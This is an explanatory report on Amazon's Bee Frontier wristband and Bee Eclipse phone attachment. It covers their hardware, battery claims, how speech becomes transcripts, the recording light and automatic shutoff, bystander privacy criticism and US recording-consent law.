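# Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse: hardware and features

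## What Amazon announced, and Bee before it

On October 15, 2026, Amazon announced Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, two small microphones that turn conversations into written notes. Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, while Eclipse, which is about the size of a credit card, attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Both work with the Bee app, which shows a transcript and summary of each conversation and, for subscribers, suggests to-dos based on it. Amazon bought the startup behind the app, also called Bee, in 2025. *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices* (Low, 2026) described Frontier and Eclipse as the startup's first new products since then.

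Amazon's announcement (2026) gives small, domestic examples: coffee plans made in passing, a promise to buy dish soap, and a family phone call about a holiday that covers arrival times and favorite restaurants. The company presents Bee as a way to keep details that people forget. CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026) led with the listening. Both descriptions are accurate, because Bee needs a microphone to make its notes.

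Amazon gives the two devices the same job, though it pitches Frontier at people on the go and illustrates Eclipse with a phone call. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026), Amazon says Eclipse can process conversations in the room as well as both sides of a call. Amazon also announced a desktop version of the app and new links to its shopping site and to Alexa+, its voice assistant. A single subscription, Bee Pro, covers both devices for $11.99 a month. Low called the devices cheap and colorful but warned that buyers would need the subscription to make the most of them.

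### What is on sale, and where

Frontier went on sale for $74.99 the day Amazon announced it, but Eclipse did not. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, reported that Eclipse would be "available soon" for $99.99, with no date. *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026), a Tech Stories Online blog post that earns commission on Amazon links, also reported that on launch day Amazon's US store had Frontier in stock and offered only an email alert for Eclipse. On October 19, EconoTimes reported that Amazon still had not announced a release date. It is uncertain whether Eclipse has gone on sale since then.

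Sales are confirmed only in the United States, where Amazon's store lists the devices in dollars. Bee stated on an undated help page that it shipped only to US customers, but the page names only the Bee Pioneer, the company's first wristband, so the policy may not apply to Frontier and Eclipse. Four days after the launch, the Japanese mobile-phone news site ケータイ Watch reported in *米アマゾン、AIデバイス「Bee Frontier」「Bee Eclipse」を発表* (2026) that Amazon had disclosed nothing about a release in Japan.

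### From a voice to a note

While the microphones are on, the device sends sound to the owner's phone, which passes it over the internet to servers. Software on the servers turns the sound into a transcript and the transcript into a summary, then sends the results back to the app. In this report, "capture" means the period when the microphones are on and sending speech for processing. "Recording" would suggest an audio file that someone can play back later, and Amazon says that no such file survives.

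The devices rely mainly on two kinds of software. The first, speech recognition, converts sound into text. A microphone produces a series of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second. A typical recognizer cuts the series into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, and feeds the measurements to a neural network. The network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on recordings that already have correct transcripts. It searches for the most probable sequence of words given the sound.

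A speech recognizer searches for the most likely words, which are not always the right ones. "Four fifteen" sounds much like "four fifty", so if two friends agree to meet at "four fifteen" in a loud café and noise covers the last syllable, the recognizer may print the wrong time in a sentence that otherwise reads normally.

A language model then writes the summary. It is also a neural network, but engineers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given the transcript and an instruction to summarize it, the model generates the summary piece by piece, each depending on what came before. Because Bee's summaries start from the transcript, a wrong time there is likely to appear in the summary and in any reminder or calendar invitation based on it. The model can sometimes correct an error from context, for instance if one friend later mentions being free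 only until half past four, but a short exchange may contain no such clue.

Amazon says that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it, so the owner cannot listen to it again. In the same announcement, Amazon also says that audio is "never stored", which is consistent with deletion after processing only if "stored" means kept after processing, because software has to hold sound at least briefly to work on it. Transcripts and summaries stay available in the app after the audio is deleted, which makes Bee useful as a memory aid but also makes it important who can read them.

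### The startup and the Pioneer

Maria de Lourdes Zollo and Ethan Sutin founded Bee after working together at the screen-sharing app Squad and at Twitter, according to AI Engineer's short profile *Bee, Amazon*. Zollo is chief executive and Sutin chief technology officer. Bee's legal name was Bluush Inc. Bee showed its first device, the Bee Pioneer, at the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas in January 2025 and sold it for $49.99.

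The Pioneer was a plastic wristband. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) compared it to a Fitbit, though the resemblance is mostly in the shape. The Pioneer collected speech through two microphones and had one button. It came with a yellow band, a black band and a clip for a belt or pocket. The company said the battery lasted up to seven days, and it charged over USB-C.

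Bee's single button had three functions. A short press started or stopped capture, and a green light stayed on while capture ran. A double press made Bee process the current conversation. A long press switched on what the company called walk-and-talk mode.

Press coverage often called the Pioneer "always-listening", which is only partly fair. The wearer could switch capture off with the button, and by default the device also stopped by itself after a stretch of silence. Owners could set that stretch anywhere from five minutes to 24 hours. The shortest setting would end capture soon after the room went quiet, even if the wearer forgot the button, while the longest could let a single press in the morning cover the whole day, including every bystander (a person whose speech Bee captures but who does not own the device) who came within range. Depending on the setting, which only the owner could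 see, the wristband could be a meeting recorder or something close to an always-on microphone.

Bee was less careful in its claims about accuracy. On its early product page, it promised "perfect understanding" whether the wearer was in a quiet office or on a busy construction site. No speech recognizer achieves that, and construction noise makes recognition especially hard. Amazon makes a milder claim for Frontier, that its two microphones and noise filtering help in a crowded restaurant or an open office.

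Bee relies on microphones, so it may pick up a phone number that a colleague reads aloud but will miss one held up on a card. Amazon says people can connect their photos to Bee to add "a visual layer" to their daily memories.

### Why Amazon bought it

On July 22, 2025, Bee announced the purchase on its website and Zollo posted about it on LinkedIn. Zollo wrote that Amazon would help bring "truly personal agentic AI" to more customers; "agentic" software carries out tasks as well as answering questions. An Amazon spokesperson told Retail Dive that the deal had been signed but had not yet closed. Amazon did not disclose the price. Bee joined Amazon before the end of the year. A daily.dev summary of TechCrunch's reporting puts Bee's team at eight people, working from San Francisco.

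Amazon has said little publicly about why it bought Bee, and most of what it has said is praise. MacDailyNews' *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, as saying in January 2026 that "Maria and her team are incredible inventors". According to GeekWire, Rausch also told reporters that month that taking Alexa+ further beyond the home would be a big push for 2026, and hinted at new "personal mobile devices". Most people use Alexa through a speaker in the kitchen or living room, while Bee's customers were using their devices in meetings, lectures and interviews, where Amazon had little presence. This suggests that Amazon bought Bee to reach people outside the home. The daily.dev summary gives the same explanation, which fits what Amazon has done since, though it comes from press coverage and not from a detailed statement by the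 company.

Bee's business model seems to have suited Amazon, though it was probably not a reason for the deal. Bee was already planning a subscription when Amazon bought it, and Retail Dive pointed out that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had long focused on recurring revenue. But Amazon's subscription revenue had just risen 9% in a quarter, to $11.7 billion, and a $50 wristband could add little to that.

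In a post that Amazon published, Bee's founders wrote that the attraction "wasn't just the scale" but also the chance to reach people through products already in their lives. They called Bee and Alexa "natural complements" and described the shared goal as "ambient AI", meaning assistance that is available everywhere and stays in the background until someone needs it.

### From January to October 2026

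Amazon presented Bee at CES in January 2026 as the newest addition to its devices division. Zollo wrote that the team had shipped four major features in the 90 days since joining: Voice Notes, Actions, Daily Insights and Templates. Amazon declined to tell GeekWire whether or how it would connect Bee to Alexa, although the founders had described the two as a natural pair.

The October announcement was that owners can connect Bee to Alexa+, the newer, conversational version of Alexa. Alexa+ is built on language models and keeps track of context, so a person can pick up an earlier exchange. It runs on Amazon's Echo speakers, in a phone app and in a web browser, and Amazon has been adding it to other companies' products, including Sonos speakers, Samsung televisions and BMW cars. Owners who connect Bee can ask Alexa aloud for a meeting summary or say, in an example from Bee's *Your personal wearable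 AI*, "What are my Bee to-dos?" The Bee device still captures the notes, and Alexa+ gives owners a way to hear them.

Rao observed that AI transcription devices are abundant and that Amazon is counting on its assistant and its store to set Bee apart. A rival can match a microphone and a summary fairly easily, but would have a harder time matching a speaker already in the customer's home or a store that already has their address. Most of that advantage disappears for a buyer who uses neither Alexa nor Amazon's store, and Bee then has to compete on the quality of its notes.

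Bee told people who had bought a Pioneer before October 15, 2026 that they would keep their existing features for free, but would need Bee Pro for new ones such as the desktop app. Someone who paid $49.99 for a Pioneer on October 14 therefore keeps everything it could do that day at no further cost, while someone who paid $74.99 for a Frontier the next day gets a free month of Bee Pro, then has summaries and 14 days of history unless they subscribe.

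## The hardware of Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse

Frontier costs $25 more than the Pioneer and has mostly the same parts: two microphones, one button, a light and a battery that should last about a week. Its clearest physical improvement is better water protection. Eclipse is a bigger change because it sits on the phone, but Amazon's announcement gives fewer details about it.

### Bee Frontier

Frontier comes with what Amazon calls an "ultra-soft" silicone wristband, meant for all-day wear. TechCrunch found the Pioneer's band unreliable in a trial. The announcement does not give band sizes or list what is in the box. The Pioneer came without a charging cable, according to Bee.

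Owners can also clip Frontier to their clothes, where it can pick up their own voices more strongly. The intensity of a voice in open air falls with the square of the distance. A device might be 20 centimeters from the wearer's mouth on a shirt collar and 50 centimeters away on a wrist resting on a table, so the wearer's voice would be about six times as intense at the collar. Clipping it there does little to strengthen the voice of a friend across the table, who is roughly as far from the collar as from the wrist.

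Frontier has two microphones with what Amazon calls "advanced noise filtering". Amazon does not explain the filtering in its announcement, but devices with two microphones commonly compare when a sound reaches each one. If the microphones are two centimeters apart, a voice from one side reaches the nearer one about 60 millionths of a second early. Software can use such differences to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken the rest. This helps more against a coffee grinder behind the wearer than against a loud conversation at the next table, particularly if that table is in the same direction as the person the wearer is talking to.

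Amazon also says the filtering lets Frontier "take note of what matters and ignore what doesn't". Microphones can favor a voice that is close or comes from a certain direction, but determining whether the words matter requires software that processes them.

The water-resistance rating is IP67. The 6 means dust cannot get in, and the 7 means the device survives half an hour under up to a meter of fresh water. Rain, hand-washing, and a short fall into a sink should therefore do no harm. The test uses still water, so it does not cover the force of a swimmer's stroke or a shower jet, or exposure to soap or salt. Bee told Pioneer owners that their device could handle light exposure to water but that they should not swim or shower with it. Frontier has a firmer rating, but IP67 alone does not show that it is safe to swim with.

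The button turns the microphones on and off, and the light shows when they are on. The battery charges through USB-C, and Amazon claims it lasts up to seven days per charge. Frontier comes in Onyx, Lavender and Sage and costs $74.99, 50% more than the Pioneer, not including the Bee Pro subscription.

### What Frontier leaves out

Rao likened Frontier's shape to a fitness band but said it has no display or health tracking. Because it has no screen, the owner has to open the app to read a note or find out that Bee has misheard a name. Frontier also cannot show the time, so it does not replace a watch, but it saves the power that a screen would use.

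The phone makes up for some of this. Pioneer owners can see the battery percentage on the app's home screen, according to Bee's guide to that device. Bee also says its service works with the Apple Watch. Someone who already wears one can clip Frontier to a shirt instead of wearing a device on each wrist.

Frontier has no health sensors, so it cannot measure a pulse or count steps. Amazon says owners can connect Bee to Apple HealthKit, the iPhone's store of health data, "to build a more complete picture" of their wellness, but those readings have to come from another device, such as a watch or the phone.

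Amazon lists no speaker among Frontier's parts. The Pioneer probably has none, since the beep that confirms its voice mode comes from the owner's phone. If Frontier works the same way, it cannot read reminders aloud or play a sound to alert people in the room that capture has begun. An owner who wants to hear a to-do list would have to use the phone or an Alexa device.

Amazon does not list a camera for the Frontier wristband, so people near someone wearing it have to think about what they say but not about being filmed by it.

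### Bee Eclipse

Amazon describes Eclipse as slim, light and "about the size of a credit card", but the announcement doesn't include its measurements or weight. A standard card is 85.6 by 54 millimeters and 0.76 millimeters thick. The comparison probably applies only to the length and width. The metal tip of a USB-C plug is 2.4 millimeters high, about three times the thickness of a card, so if Eclipse has an ordinary USB-C socket, it must be thicker than the tip.

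Eclipse attaches to the back of the phone with magnets. Rao wrote that it fits "supported phones", but neither Rao's article nor the announcement lists them. Most iPhones since the iPhone 12 have a ring of magnets in the back, which Apple calls MagSafe. Some recent Android phones have a similar ring, and many others need a magnetic case. A thick case without magnets may weaken the grip, even on a phone with built-in magnets.

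The phone also has to run the Bee app, which is available for iPhones and, in the United States, for phones with Android 13 or newer. A four-year-old Android phone might run the app but have nothing for Eclipse to attach to. A magnetic case would probably solve that, although Amazon's announcement does not mention one. Buyers with such a phone may want to wait for a list of supported models.

Eclipse takes up the place where people put other magnetic accessories, so it cannot be attached at the same time as a card wallet or grip, and it would get in the way of a wireless charger. When the phone lies screen up, Eclipse is between the phone and the table, which could muffle a microphone on its outer face. Laying the phone screen down would avoid this but hide the screen. The announcement does not give the position of the microphones, so it is unclear how much this affects the notes.

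Like Frontier, Eclipse has a single button and a light, and it charges through USB-C. It comes in Silver, Midnight, Honey and Blush. It costs $99.99, twice as much as the Pioneer. EconoTimes gave this as a starting price, so there may be more expensive versions. Amazon claims more than 21 days of battery life, which Rao attributed to Eclipse's larger size. That is plausible because a larger case can hold a larger battery, but the announcement does not give the capacity of either device's battery.

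### The three devices side by side

"Not given" in the table means that the figure is missing from Amazon's announcement or, for the Pioneer, from Bee's product page.

| | Frontier | Eclipse | Pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $74.99 | $99.99 | $49.99 |
| Position | Wrist or clothing | Back of a phone | Wrist or clothing |
| Colors | Onyx, Lavender, Sage | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush | Yellow and black bands |
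| Microphones | Two | Not given | Two |
| Buttons | One | One | One |
| Charging | USB-C | USB-C | USB-C |
| Claimed battery life | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days | 7 days ("160+ hours") |
| Water resistance | IP67 | Not given | Resistant, not waterproof |
| Size | Not given | About a credit card | Not given |
| Weight | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Onboard storage | Not given | Not given | Not given |

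Onboard storage is probably the most important of the missing figures. If a Frontier wearer leaves the phone on a desk and walks to an hour-long meeting at the other end of the building, Bee can process the meeting only if the wristband can store the audio until the wearer gets back.

An Eclipse owner is less likely to have this problem because the device and the phone move together. The phone can still lose its internet connection, for instance in a basement, and something must then store the audio until the connection returns. Amazon promises to delete audio after processing it, which rules out a permanent archive on the device but would allow temporary storage.

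### Battery life

A device that lasts seven days needs about 52 charges a year, and one that lasts 21 days needs about 17. Amazon says Frontier lasts "up to" seven days and Eclipse "more than" 21, so 52 should be the fewest charges Frontier needs and 17 the most Eclipse needs. Rao wrote "up to 21 days" for Eclipse, which turns Amazon's minimum battery life into a maximum. Someone who charges their devices weekly out of habit will charge either one 52 times a year.

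These calculations depend on the accuracy of the claims behind them, and the announcement does not say how many hours a day the microphones were on in Amazon's tests. It says Frontier is meant to stay with its owner "through a full week without interruption", which could mean a week of constant capture or a week on the wrist with the microphones on for part of each day.

Bee's claim for the Pioneer came closer to constant use. The company advertised seven days, or more than 160 hours (a full week is 168), and said this made "continuous AI presence" possible. "Presence" is a vague word, though. The Pioneer's microphones turn off automatically after a period of silence, so they would normally be off while the wearer slept. Bee later softened the claim to "up to" seven days on a help page.

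Eclipse is very unlikely to be able to capture sound for the full 21 days, because it is only the size of a credit card. The Plaud Note, another thin magnetic recorder that attaches to the back of an iPhone, runs for 30 hours while recording and up to 60 days on standby, according to B&H Photo's listing, *PLAUD AI NOTE Voice Recorder with MagSafe Case (Blue)*. To capture for 21 days, or 504 hours, Eclipse would have to last almost 17 times as long as the Plaud Note does while recording, and send sound to the phone throughout.

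The Plaud Note's figures also give a rough idea of what 21 days might mean. An hour of recording uses 1/30 of its battery, while an hour of standby uses 1/1,440. At those rates, a full charge would last 21 days if the owner recorded for just under an hour a day. Someone who recorded five hours of meetings a day would have to charge it every five and a half days, or 66 times a year. Eclipse has different parts and will use power at different rates, but its battery should also drain much faster with heavy use.

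Amazon's figures are therefore probably estimates for mixed use, with the microphones off most of the time. This is more certain for Eclipse than for Frontier, because seven days of continuous recording on Frontier would be only about five and a half times the Plaud Note's recording time. An owner could test either figure by leaving a fully charged device next to a radio, with capture on, and noting when the device stops.

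### Whether Eclipse captures both sides of a phone call

Amazon says that Eclipse captures both sides of a phone call, according to EconoTimes. The announcement suggests the same, but less directly. Its main example for Eclipse is a family call about a vacation, and a note of that call would be of little use if it contained only the owner's half. The announcement also says that the device prompts users to get permission from the people on a call. Bee's website promises to process "both sides of every call", but does not specify a device.

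The claim is believable because other devices already do this, but it is harder than capturing a conversation in a room. Any nearby microphone can pick up the owner's voice, but the other caller's voice comes from a small speaker held against the owner's ear, so very little of it reaches the air around the phone.

One solution is to turn on speakerphone. Hedy, which makes a note-taking app, recommends this in *Recording Phone Calls on iPhone*, with the app running on a second device nearby. Any Bee device, including Frontier and the Pioneer, should be able to capture a call this way because the phone plays the other caller's voice aloud. The drawback is that everyone else in the room can hear it too.

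Software on the phone is a limited alternative because phone makers restrict access to call audio, even though the phone has both voices in digital form. Apps from other companies can mostly use the microphone but don't get a reliable feed of both sides of an ordinary call, according to Sacra's *Pocket's contact mic bypasses OS limits*. Hedy's own app can't access the call's audio, and it stops recording when a call comes in on the same phone.

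Some magnetic recorders avoid the problem with a contact microphone, which senses vibrations in a solid object. When the other caller speaks, the earpiece slightly shakes the body of the phone, and a sensor pressed against the back can turn that movement into an electrical signal. Sacra describes a device called Pocket that picks up both speakers this way with speakerphone off. Magmo is another snap-on recorder with a vibration sensor, and its makers say in Prelaunch's *Record Calls. Clearly. Freely* that the sensor also reduces background noise. This makes sense because street noise shakes a phone much less than its earpiece does.

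Eclipse is in the right place for a contact microphone, but Amazon does not mention one in the announcement. The position would suit speakerphone calls just as well. Amazon claims that Eclipse captures both sides of a call, but it is unclear whether this works when the owner holds the phone to one ear. If it requires speakerphone, someone who takes private calls on a train could not use the feature for them. An owner could test this by making a call in a quiet room with speakerphone off and checking whether the other person's words appear in the transcript.

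"Every call" is probably too strong. If the owner uses earbuds, the other caller's voice plays in the owner's ears while the phone stays silent and almost still, so neither an ordinary microphone nor a contact microphone on the back of the phone would pick up much of that voice. Eclipse could capture both sides of such a call only if it had access to the call's audio inside the phone, and Amazon's announcement does not mention such access.

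### Eclipse and the Plaud Note

The Plaud Note resembles Eclipse in shape and purpose. It is 0.117 inches (about three millimeters) thick and weighs 1.04 ounces. It slides into a magnetic case that attaches to an iPhone 12 or later, whereas Eclipse attaches by itself. The Plaud Note has one microphone for recording, and a B&H Photo employee told a customer that it records phone calls without speakerphone. Buyers have less information about whether Eclipse can do the same.

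The main difference is that the Plaud Note saves audio files, while Eclipse, according to Amazon, keeps no audio files. The Plaud Note has 64 gigabytes of internal memory. Uncompressed speech at the quality speech recognizers commonly use takes up about 115 megabytes an hour, so the memory could hold roughly 550 hours, or about what the device can record on 18 full charges.

If a recognizer gets the time of a meeting wrong, the owner of a Plaud Note can play back the audio to check. An Eclipse owner can only look for clues in the text. Bee's comparison of plans lists transcripts as a Bee Pro feature, so owners who do not subscribe have only the summary after their free month. A better recognizer in two years' time could also transcribe an old Plaud recording again, which would not be possible for a conversation that Bee had transcribed wrongly.

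Because it saves files, the Plaud Note can also record where the phone has no connection and leave transcription for later. But speaker labels and custom summary templates require a paid subscription, and one reviewer on B&H Photo's site warned that the 300 free minutes a month "go fast". Many office workers spend more than five hours in meetings in a single week.

If Eclipse works as Amazon describes, it keeps text but no audio, which avoids some of the harm a recording can do. Someone who finds or steals a recorder may get hours of other people's voices, and a colleague who would accept a written summary of a meeting may not want the owner to keep the audio. The text can be just as revealing, though. A reporter who needs exact quotations is better off with the Plaud Note, because an editor may ask to hear them. Someone who mainly wants to remember what the family decided about a vacation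 gives up much less by choosing Eclipse.

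## How recording starts, stops and is signalled

Both Bee devices have a button that turns the microphones off, so "always listening", the phrase many launch reports used for Bee, needs a more exact meaning. Shukla (2026) used it in the headline *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*, and Romero (2026) applied it to Eclipse in *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say*. Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026) went further, describing devices that "continuously record".

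### What "always listening" means

A smart speaker such as the Amazon Echo waits for a wake word. Its microphones are on nearly all the time, and a small program inside the speaker compares the last moments of sound with the word "Alexa". If they match, the speaker sends the request that follows to a server; otherwise it discards the sound.

The dictation key on a phone transcribes one message per press and stops when the speaker has finished.

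After one press, the device sends all speech within range for processing, whoever is talking, until the owner presses again or the room has been quiet for long enough. Neither Amazon nor Bee describes a wake word. The device also seems to need another press to restart after a silence. Bee's *Troubleshooting* suggests a longer silence setting for a Pioneer that "stops capturing by itself", which would hardly be necessary if a voice could restart it.

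"Always listening" can mean that a device's microphones are always on, which is true of an Echo but not of Bee. It can also mean that the device sends everything people say for processing, which only Bee does, and only during capture. If a family asks Alexa to set one timer during a two-hour dinner, the Echo sends Amazon a few seconds of speech, barring accidental activations, while a Bee wristband that someone switched on before the meal sends two hours of it.

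All three devices can fairly be described as capturing audio continuously once someone has switched them on. Total Retail's *Amazon Buying AI Wearables Startup Bee* came close to this description when it reported that the Pioneer records everything it hears unless the user mutes it, but it left out the automatic shutoff.

### The button

Bee's *Pioneer Hardware Interactions* lists four uses for the Pioneer's one button. For the new devices, Rao described only the most important use, turning the microphones on and off.

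| Press | Pioneer | Frontier and Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Starts or stops capture | Turns the microphones on or off |
| Twice | Processes the current conversation immediately | Not confirmed |
| Press and hold | Asks Bee a question | Not confirmed |
| Five times, quickly | Resets the device or pairs it with a new phone | Not confirmed |

A single press starts capture if it is off and stops it if it is on. An owner who presses the button before a private conversation, wrongly believing that capture is on, will start capture. The owner has to check the light after pressing, which is harder with a device clipped to a collar than with one on the wrist.

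A double press is useful when someone wants notes from one meeting before the next begins. Bee's guide does not say that a double press also turns the microphones off, so a single press is the safer choice for privacy. Owners can change what a double press does. It can bookmark the conversation instead, according to Bee's *Just speak naturally, no special commands needed*.

Pressing and holding the Pioneer's button opens a voice mode for questions, though owners can set it to leave a voice note instead. If capture is off, the light comes on while voice mode is active. The phone also beeps, which makes voice mode easier for other people to notice than ordinary capture. A single press may start hours of capture, but Bee's guide mentions no sound for it.

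How recording starts, stops and is signalled does not depend on the subscription. Bee's free plan includes capture, so an owner who stops paying for Bee Pro can still capture other people's speech.

### Automatic shutoff

The Pioneer's silence timer defaults to 15 minutes and can be set as low as five. Frontier has a similar timer. Rao gave 10 and 15 minutes as example settings, but not the full range or the default. Eclipse probably has the timer too, since Amazon mentioned automatic shutoff when defending both devices.

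The timer restarts whenever someone speaks, so it protects against a forgotten device much less in a room full of people than in an empty one. For example, a patient might start capture on the way to a doctor's appointment and forget about it. If the receptionist then asks another patient in the waiting room for a date of birth and the reason for the visit, the device can capture both answers, and each one restarts the timer.

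The setting can greatly affect how long capture continues. If people in the waiting room make short remarks at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per minute, and capture stops after *T* minutes without one, the average wait until capture stops is (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* minutes. If remarks average one every five minutes, the average wait is about 95 minutes with the 15-minute setting and less than nine minutes with the five-minute setting.

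In a busier room, with one remark a minute, even the five-minute setting would take almost two and a half hours to turn off the microphone. The 15-minute setting would take more than six years, so the microphone would still be on when the patient's appointment began. Real conversation comes in bursts, with longer gaps than in the model, but a television could fill those gaps if any sound keeps the microphone on. Rao wrote that the microphone turns off if the device detects no audio, which suggests that any sound might keep it on.

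A short setting can make Bee miss part of a conversation. If two friends on a long walk say nothing for six minutes and then start talking again, Bee on the five-minute setting would miss the rest of the conversation unless one of them noticed that the light was off.

The Pioneer's product page said that owners would "in the future" be able to mark places where the device pauses automatically. This would work better in a waiting room, because a patient could mark the clinic once and not have to think about it again. Rao mentioned only the silence timer for the new devices. Bee also planned to let owners name topics that it should never process, but this would give bystanders limited protection, because software must process at least a few words of a conversation to tell that it is about someone's health.

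### The light, and who can see it

The Pioneer's light is green during capture, but Rao did not give the color of Frontier's.

A long sleeve can completely hide the light when the device is worn on the wrist. Eclipse's light is on the back of the phone, where fingers can cover it. If the owner lays the phone on a table with the screen up, the light probably faces the table. The person at the other end of a phone call cannot see the light.

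Meta's camera glasses now stop recording if the wearer covers the warning light, according to Tom's Guide's *Less pervert-y?*. Amazon has not announced anything similar for Bee, and the approach would suit Bee less well. Little normally covers the front of glasses, so a covered light is good evidence that someone is hiding it. A wristband that stopped whenever fabric covered its light would be of little use in winter, when people wear long sleeves, and Eclipse would stop whenever its owner picked up the phone. People could hear a short sound at the start of recording even if a sleeve covered the light, but anyone who arrived later would miss it.

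A recording light can be hard to see even when it is uncovered. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reported that a German privacy agency found the light on Meta's glasses "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight. A light on the wrist may be even easier to miss than one on glasses, because people tend to look at each other's faces during a conversation.

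Now suppose that a visitor does notice a small green light on the host's wristband. Nothing about the color shows that it means capture:

- On a Garmin camera, solid red means that it is recording video, while solid green can mean that it is formatting its memory card, according to Garmin's *Camera Status LED* (2025).
- On one of Google's Nest doorbells, solid green means that everything is working normally and that the doorbell could be recording, according to Google's *Nest camera and doorbell lights and sounds*.
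- On Amazon's own Echo Frames glasses, a green power light means a full battery, according to Amazon's *Understanding Lights on Echo Frames (2nd Generation) and Smart Glasses with Alexa*.

Many fitness bands also shine green light on the skin to measure the wearer's pulse, and Frontier looks like a fitness band. A visitor could reasonably think the host is tracking heart rate or has just charged the device. Few people in 2026 know what Bee is, and the light works as a warning only for those who do.

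### The bystander criticism and Amazon's reply

The day after the launch, *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reported a criticism by Jeff Williams, now chief information security officer at Sigma360 and formerly a senior principal security engineer at Amazon Web Services (The Org, *Jeff Williams*). Williams said that the consent prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer but not the people whose speech the device records.

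Amazon replied by citing its safeguards, including automatic shutoff and reminders that users should ask permission. Both exist, but neither directly addresses Williams's criticism. The shutoff works only when the room is silent, whereas bystanders need protection while they are speaking. The reminders go to the wearer, which is what Williams criticized.

Williams's argument is strongest for the prompt, which only the owner sees. It is a little too strong for the light, since someone sitting opposite a bare wrist can see it as well as the wearer can, though they are unlikely to understand it. Amazon could also argue that a reminder reaches bystanders indirectly, when the owner reads it and then asks for their consent. That depends on the owner being considerate and seeing the reminder at the right moment. It is unclear how often the reminders appear, and an owner who saw one only during setup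 could easily forget it by the time a neighbor visited a month later.

Products of this kind commonly rely on the wearer to respect bystanders. Google uses the setup screen of its smart glasses to tell wearers not to record people without permission and not to cover the light, according to GadgetBond's *Google details privacy safeguards for its AI smart glasses* (2026). Bystanders still depend on the wearer to follow such instructions, and they cannot check the app to see whether capture is on.

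Siegler (2026), who bought and tried a Bee, described in *Bee Here Now* a dispute with a hotel over a drink Siegler had not ordered. Bee had captured the conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched Siegler's memory. Siegler found this useful but also wondered whether capturing the conversation was legal, and did not mention asking the bartender first.

### Consent under US law

The answer to Siegler's question depends mainly on the state. Federal law lets a person record a conversation if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. *Asking for consent before you capture a note*, a help page from the software company Blinq, lists 12 states that require everyone's consent, including California, Florida and Washington.

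Under New York's one-party rule, an owner who has lunch with a friend can lawfully record the conversation without telling the friend, because the owner is part of it and consents. In California, the owner would also need the friend's consent if the two could reasonably expect the conversation to be private. Siegler took part in the conversation with the bartender, so one person's consent would be enough in New York. In California, a court might have to decide whether talk across a hotel bar is private.

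Under the one-party rule, the person who consents must be part of the conversation, so an owner cannot legally record everything within earshot. Suppose an owner in New York goes to answer the door and leaves a phone on the dinner table with Eclipse attached and recording. If the guests then talk privately about their host, nobody in that conversation has agreed to be recorded, and the owner may be breaking the law. The waiting room raises the same issue, since the patient with the wristband is not part of the conversation between the receptionist and the other patient. The answer there would depend largely on whether those two could expect privacy, which is doubtful when they are speaking across a crowded room.

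Consent rules for the two devices can also differ within a state, which lists of states don't show. Nevada requires everyone's consent for phone calls but only one party's for face-to-face conversations, so recording a call with Eclipse requires more permission than recording a dinner conversation with Frontier. Oregon, which is not on Blinq's list, does roughly the opposite. One party's consent is enough for a call, but someone who records a face-to-face conversation generally has to tell the people in it. It is harder to tell which rule applies to calls between states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's stricter rule to calls that a brokerage recorded in Georgia. An Eclipse owner in New York who phones a relative in Los Angeles should therefore ask before recording.

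Amazon says Bee deletes the audio after processing it, but this probably does not remove the need for consent. The federal Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and "contents" includes the substance or meaning of what someone said. A transcript keeps that substance after the audio is deleted. California's law covers eavesdropping with an electronic device as well as recording. Owners would also find it hard to argue that Bee does not record, since Amazon wrote that the Pioneer's green light shows when the device is "recording". A court could still treat a short summary differently from an audio file, so the question is not fully settled.

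Goodmeet makes a similar product, note-taking software that transcribes calls on the user's own computer and never stores the audio. *Asking for consent before you record*, published by Goodmeet, still recommends telling the other people at the start of a call, because the software's recording indicator appears only on the user's screen. It also recommends asking again whenever someone new joins a recurring meeting. This is company advice, not a statement of the law, but it suits Bee well because an owner can ask before pressing the button and leave capture off if anyone says no.

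## How speech becomes a transcript

Suppose someone wearing Frontier is at dinner in a busy restaurant, and a friend across the table says, "I can't do the thirtieth, but Dana can." Bee could change the meaning by transcribing "can't" as "can" or "thirtieth" as "thirteenth", or by attributing the words to the wrong person. The sentence goes through eight steps before it reaches the app, and Amazon and Bee only partly explain most of them.

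| Step | What Amazon or Bee says | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones | Frontier has two, with noise filtering | How the filtering works |
| Link to the phone | The device pairs with a phone | Bluetooth carries compressed sound |
| Upload | The phone connects to Bee's servers | The sound takes this route |
| Speech recognition | Bee processes audio in real time | A server does the work |
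| Speaker identification | The owner trains the Pioneer on their voice | How Bee tells other people apart |
| Splitting into conversations | A double press on the Pioneer processes the current conversation | What else ends a conversation |
| Deletion | Bee deletes audio after processing it | How soon |
| Display | Transcripts and summaries appear in the app | Nothing important |

### From the microphones to the servers

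Frontier's microphones pick up the friend's voice along with the rest of the room. Software can line up the signals from several microphones so that the voice adds up while noise that differs between microphones partly cancels out. If the noise at each microphone is completely unrelated, two microphones can double the ratio of voice to noise and four can quadruple it. The real gain is usually smaller, because microphones a few centimeters apart pick up much of the same noise. *Amazon Bee* (Fernandez, 2026) lists four microphones for Eclipse, but Amazon's announcement does not include that figure.

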